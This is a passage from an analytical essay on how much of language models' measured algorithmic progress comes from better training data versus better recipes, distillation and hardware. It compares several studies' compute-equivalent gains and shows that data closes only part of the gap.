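| New training data | 1.51× (1.45× to 1.57×) | 12.0× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× (1.49× to 1.65×) | about 15× |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.88× | about 44× |
| Headline rate | 3× | about 730× |

The gain from new recipes, 1.24× a year, compounds to about 2.4× over four years, close to the 2.85× that Gundlach's team predict from their small-scale experiments for 2019 to 2023. The gain from data is more than three times as large as the gain from recipes, but the total is still far below the headline rate. Adding six years of progress in public datasets therefore doesn't close the gap at this scale, even on benchmarks, where better data should help most.

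### Additive scores and a smaller joint gain

Patel and Han also compared all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. This seems to conflict with the joint gain of 15×, which is only a third of the product of the separate gains.

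Suppose that every score followed the equation

score = k · log C + m + d

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, m is the effect of the recipe and d is the effect of the data. The gain from a new recipe would then be 10^(m/k), using logarithms to base 10, and the gain from new data 10^(d/k). Together they would give 10^((m+d)/k), which is the product. Perfectly additive scores at every budget would therefore imply a joint gain of 44×.

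But the 88% figure describes the whole grid, while the 15× gain compares only the oldest pair with the newest. If recipes and data each improved in equal steps, and their benefits gradually overlapped more until the final joint gain fell from 44× to 15×, a sum of two effects would still explain about 97% of the variation in the grid. A large overlap for the newest pair can therefore lower the overall fit only slightly, and the actual fit leaves 12% of the variation for overlap and noise.

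Scores could even be perfectly additive at one budget without the gains multiplying, as in this invented example.

| Combination | Score at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 37.5 | 5 |
| New recipe, old data | 40.3 | 5 |
| Old recipe, new data | 42.9 | 5 |
| New recipe, new data | 45.7 | 8.5 |

The new recipe adds 2.8 points, the new data adds 5.4, and both together add exactly 8.2. With 10^19 FLOP, the old recipe and old data score 40. The new recipe alone reaches 40 with a little over a quarter of that compute, and the new data alone reaches it with a twelfth. If these savings multiplied, the new recipe and new data together would give a 44× gain, scoring 40 with 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. They need about a fifteenth of the original compute instead, because their combined score falls faster as the budget shrinks.

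Noise could also have contributed, since each combination in the grid comes from a single training run, while the scaling curves use at least three.

The gains overlap, so the credit each change gets depends on which is introduced first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, introducing the new data first credits it with 12× and leaves 1.25× for the new recipe. Introducing the recipe first credits it with 3.7× and the data with about 4×. Data then accounts for roughly half to nine-tenths of the doublings.

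### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han give several reasons their total could be too low. Some of the newer recipes include changes meant for larger models or longer passages, such as OLMo-2's extra normalization. They argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing unstable training, and that small runs can't capture this benefit. Because the recipes share a tokenizer, the total also excludes any progress in tokenizers.

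They mainly tuned the learning rate, so a recipe could look worse than it is because its other settings were poor. They therefore think the true uncertainty for the recipes is larger than their reported error ranges. They also didn't test synthetic data, text written by experts or other new sources. Most of their data collections are different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better selection can become.

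The choice of benchmark affected the results too. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that much of this material was little help on English multiple-choice questions. They expect quite different data to do well on coding benchmarks.

At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored lower than GPT-2's on the OLMES benchmarks, although it had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages. Patel and Han think benchmark noise may be responsible. Either way, their 12× gain from data can't simply replace the 3× in an account of progress measured by loss.

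### How much older web datasets differ

The 3× factor for data comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a standard test for training data. The test fixes the model and training recipe at each of several sizes and lets researchers change only the text. Training compute ranges from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, with the largest amount close to what was typical for 2023. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

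At 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, models trained on four established datasets scored similarly: 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. A model trained on Li and colleagues' dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 44.1 at about the same budget. Doubling the training text raised its score by 4.8 points, to 48.9. The same doubling added 3.2 points for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

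If doubling compute adds 3.2 to 4.8 points, as these increases suggest, then switching from C4 to RefinedWeb is roughly equivalent to using 1.5× to 1.8× the compute, and switching from C4 to DCLM-Baseline is roughly equivalent to using 4× to 9×. Both estimates are consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, who put most historical web datasets within 3× of one another and report a claimed gain of 10× for DCLM-Baseline.

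Li and colleagues also compare finished models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less compute. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since the two models came from different developers. Llama 3 8B was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla recommendation for its size, so it is easy to match with less compute.

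DCLM-Baseline appeared in 2024, so its gain can't have contributed to progress up to 2023. The comparison among older datasets is more relevant, but C4, the oldest of the four, dates only from 2019. The 3× figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the earlier move from small, curated collections to web text.

The best data for benchmarks can also differ from the best data for predicting Wikipedia. To build the new dataset, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out good documents, and they tried different sets of examples to train it. Using answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit as the good examples gave a CORE score of 41.0, while using Wikipedia articles gave 35.7. In a smaller test, adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to DCLM-Baseline lowered its average score by 1.2 points, although the same addition helped C4. Li and colleagues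 don't compare losses on WikiText, but a developer who wanted a low loss there would probably make different choices.

An exchange about two older model families shows how hard it is to identify the effect of data after the fact. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter points out that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models needed about ten times less compute than the 2023 Pythia models to match their performance on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The commenter sees no obvious algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain the difference.

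Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data may be responsible, since it included about 20 times as much text from books and far more news. He also thinks DeepMind may have tuned its model better or used undisclosed methods. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which did poorly in Patel and Han's study. That result makes the data explanation somewhat more plausible, though the study used different benchmarks and much smaller models.

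### Whether the gain from data shrinks with compute

Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from whatever is useful in it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on the same documents many times.

To test how far this goes, Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half the text, and the strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for up to 100 billion tokens, repeating the text as needed. Their main measure was average loss on three fixed collections of text, which is more relevant to the headline estimate than benchmark scores would be.

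For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions outperformed the unfiltered text however long training continued. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually outperformed all five. Large models even benefited from some deliberately damaged documents. Text with its words in random order, for example, still shows which words tend to occur together. Adding twice as much of this scrambled text at first made a 330-million-parameter model worse, but with enough training the model reached a lower loss than it did without the scrambled text.

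Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process poor text without disturbing what it has learned from good text, whereas a small model has to use the same parameters for both. They expect convincing falsehoods to teach even a large model the wrong answer.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the version filtered with RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating from such results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that all 240 trillion tokens in their source archive would overtake the filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP.

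Forethought cites this study as evidence that some gains shrink as compute grows. That seems right, but 10^30 FLOP is nearly 80 million times the typical budget for 2023. Strict filtering still helped at budgets from the historical record. In the *DataComp-LM* tests at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, keeping the top 10% of documents gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The original pool contained 57 times as many tokens as the model needed, so there was far less need to repeat text than in Mohri and colleagues' experiments.

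Li and colleagues also compared ten ways of selecting training data and found that scores at 2 × 10^19 FLOP correlated strongly with scores at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP (r = 0.84). Datasets that do well at the smaller scale therefore tend to do well at the larger one, but their compute-equivalent gains may still change in size.

A simple interpolation suggests that the gain would shrink substantially, but not disappear, at the typical 2023 compute budget. If Patel and Han's 12× gain at 10^19 FLOP fell by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute and reached 1× at 10^30 FLOP, it would be about 6× at that budget. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different filters and measures.

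A dataset's advantage can also grow with compute if the dataset improves the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who found that careful selection of training examples made error fall faster than a power law. Gundlach and colleagues add that in practice the differences between most datasets have been moderate.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

How much distillation inflates measured efficiency depends on how many small models learn from the same large one. Let T be the training compute of the large model, called the teacher, and S that of a small one, called the student. If the two perform equally well, the apparent gain is T/S, which leaves out the teacher's compute. If n students share one teacher, the gain after including each student's share is:

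T / (S + T/n)

Training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, so the apparent gain is 33× if one ignores the small loss in performance. If developers had trained BERT only to produce this one student, training both would have taken 3% more compute than training BERT alone, so there would be no saving. If ten such students share BERT's training compute, the gain is 7.7×, and with a hundred it is 25×.

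Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. If a teacher model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, it uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 7 billion parameters on those tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting only the student's training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute, even before including the teacher's training.

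Leaving out the teacher model's compute makes sense when measuring catch-up progress, but not when measuring how much compute the field needed to first reach a capability.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho says he thinks distillation and synthetic data could help explain why measured progress is so fast, but he isn't sure the numbers support this. He notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. The exclusions may be incomplete, since companies often disclose little about their training data. Even so, distillation is a more plausible explanation for recent benchmark results than for the fall in loss since 2014, because large-scale training on synthetic text became common only near the end of that period.

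### Training a GPT-2 equivalent for $73

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes includes data in his breakdown of that progress. He uses nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's CORE score. According to Karpathy, OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat takes three hours on a machine with eight H100 chips and costs $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months.

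| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 2.6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 2.3 |
| Optimizations for the hardware and training setup | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Better data | 8× | 3.0 |
| Total | 600× | 9.2 |

Byrnes says he is not an expert, has never trained a language model and didn't check the breakdown in detail. The hardware factor follows from an Epoch AI estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. He chose the other three factors to show that his general view could be consistent with the total of 600, so the match is not evidence for any of them. He makes data the largest factor because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu, and CORE tests reasoning and knowledge.

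Cheaper hardware and faster execution don't reduce the number of FLOP, so only the factors for algorithms and data should be compared with the historical estimate of 3× a year. Byrnes's guess for those two factors combined is 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Over the same period, Patel and Han's joint rate would give 24×, and the historical rate would give about 2,200×. Byrnes's guess is much closer to the small-scale experiments than to the historical estimate, but nanochat is a small model and can't show gains that appear only in larger ones.

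### How much of the gap data could fill

The table shows how different gains from data would change the two versions of the gap. The small-scale account includes tokenizers, but the reconstruction doesn't.

| Gain from data | Basis | Gap for the small-scale account | Gap for the reconstruction at 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | No progress in data | 870× | 6.5× |
| 3× | Differences among older web datasets | 290× | 2.2× |
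| 5.2× | Patel and Han's yearly rate, 2019 to 2023 | 170× | 1.3× |
| 10× | Claimed gain for DCLM-Baseline | 87× | None |
| 12× | Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | 73× | None |

Even the largest of these gains would leave most of the small-scale gap unexplained. The last two rows also include progress made after 2023. The 5.2× falls within the right period, but it depends on the assumption that gains from data and recipes multiply fully, which Patel and Han's joint result contradicts. Over four years, their joint rate gives 6.1× and their recipe rate gives 2.4×, so data adds only about 2.6× once the newer recipe is in place. This is close to the 3× from *DataComp-LM* and would reduce the reconstruction's remaining gap to about 2.5×.

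All the positive estimates in the table come from benchmark scores, so the gain in loss on Wikipedia text could be much smaller. Patel and Han rejected loss as a measure because their models were trained on different collections, but the models all use the same tokenizer, so their losses on a fixed outside text would be comparable. Mohri and colleagues tested their own models this way. Doing the same for Patel and Han's models would show how much of the 12× holds on the measure used for the 22,000× estimate.
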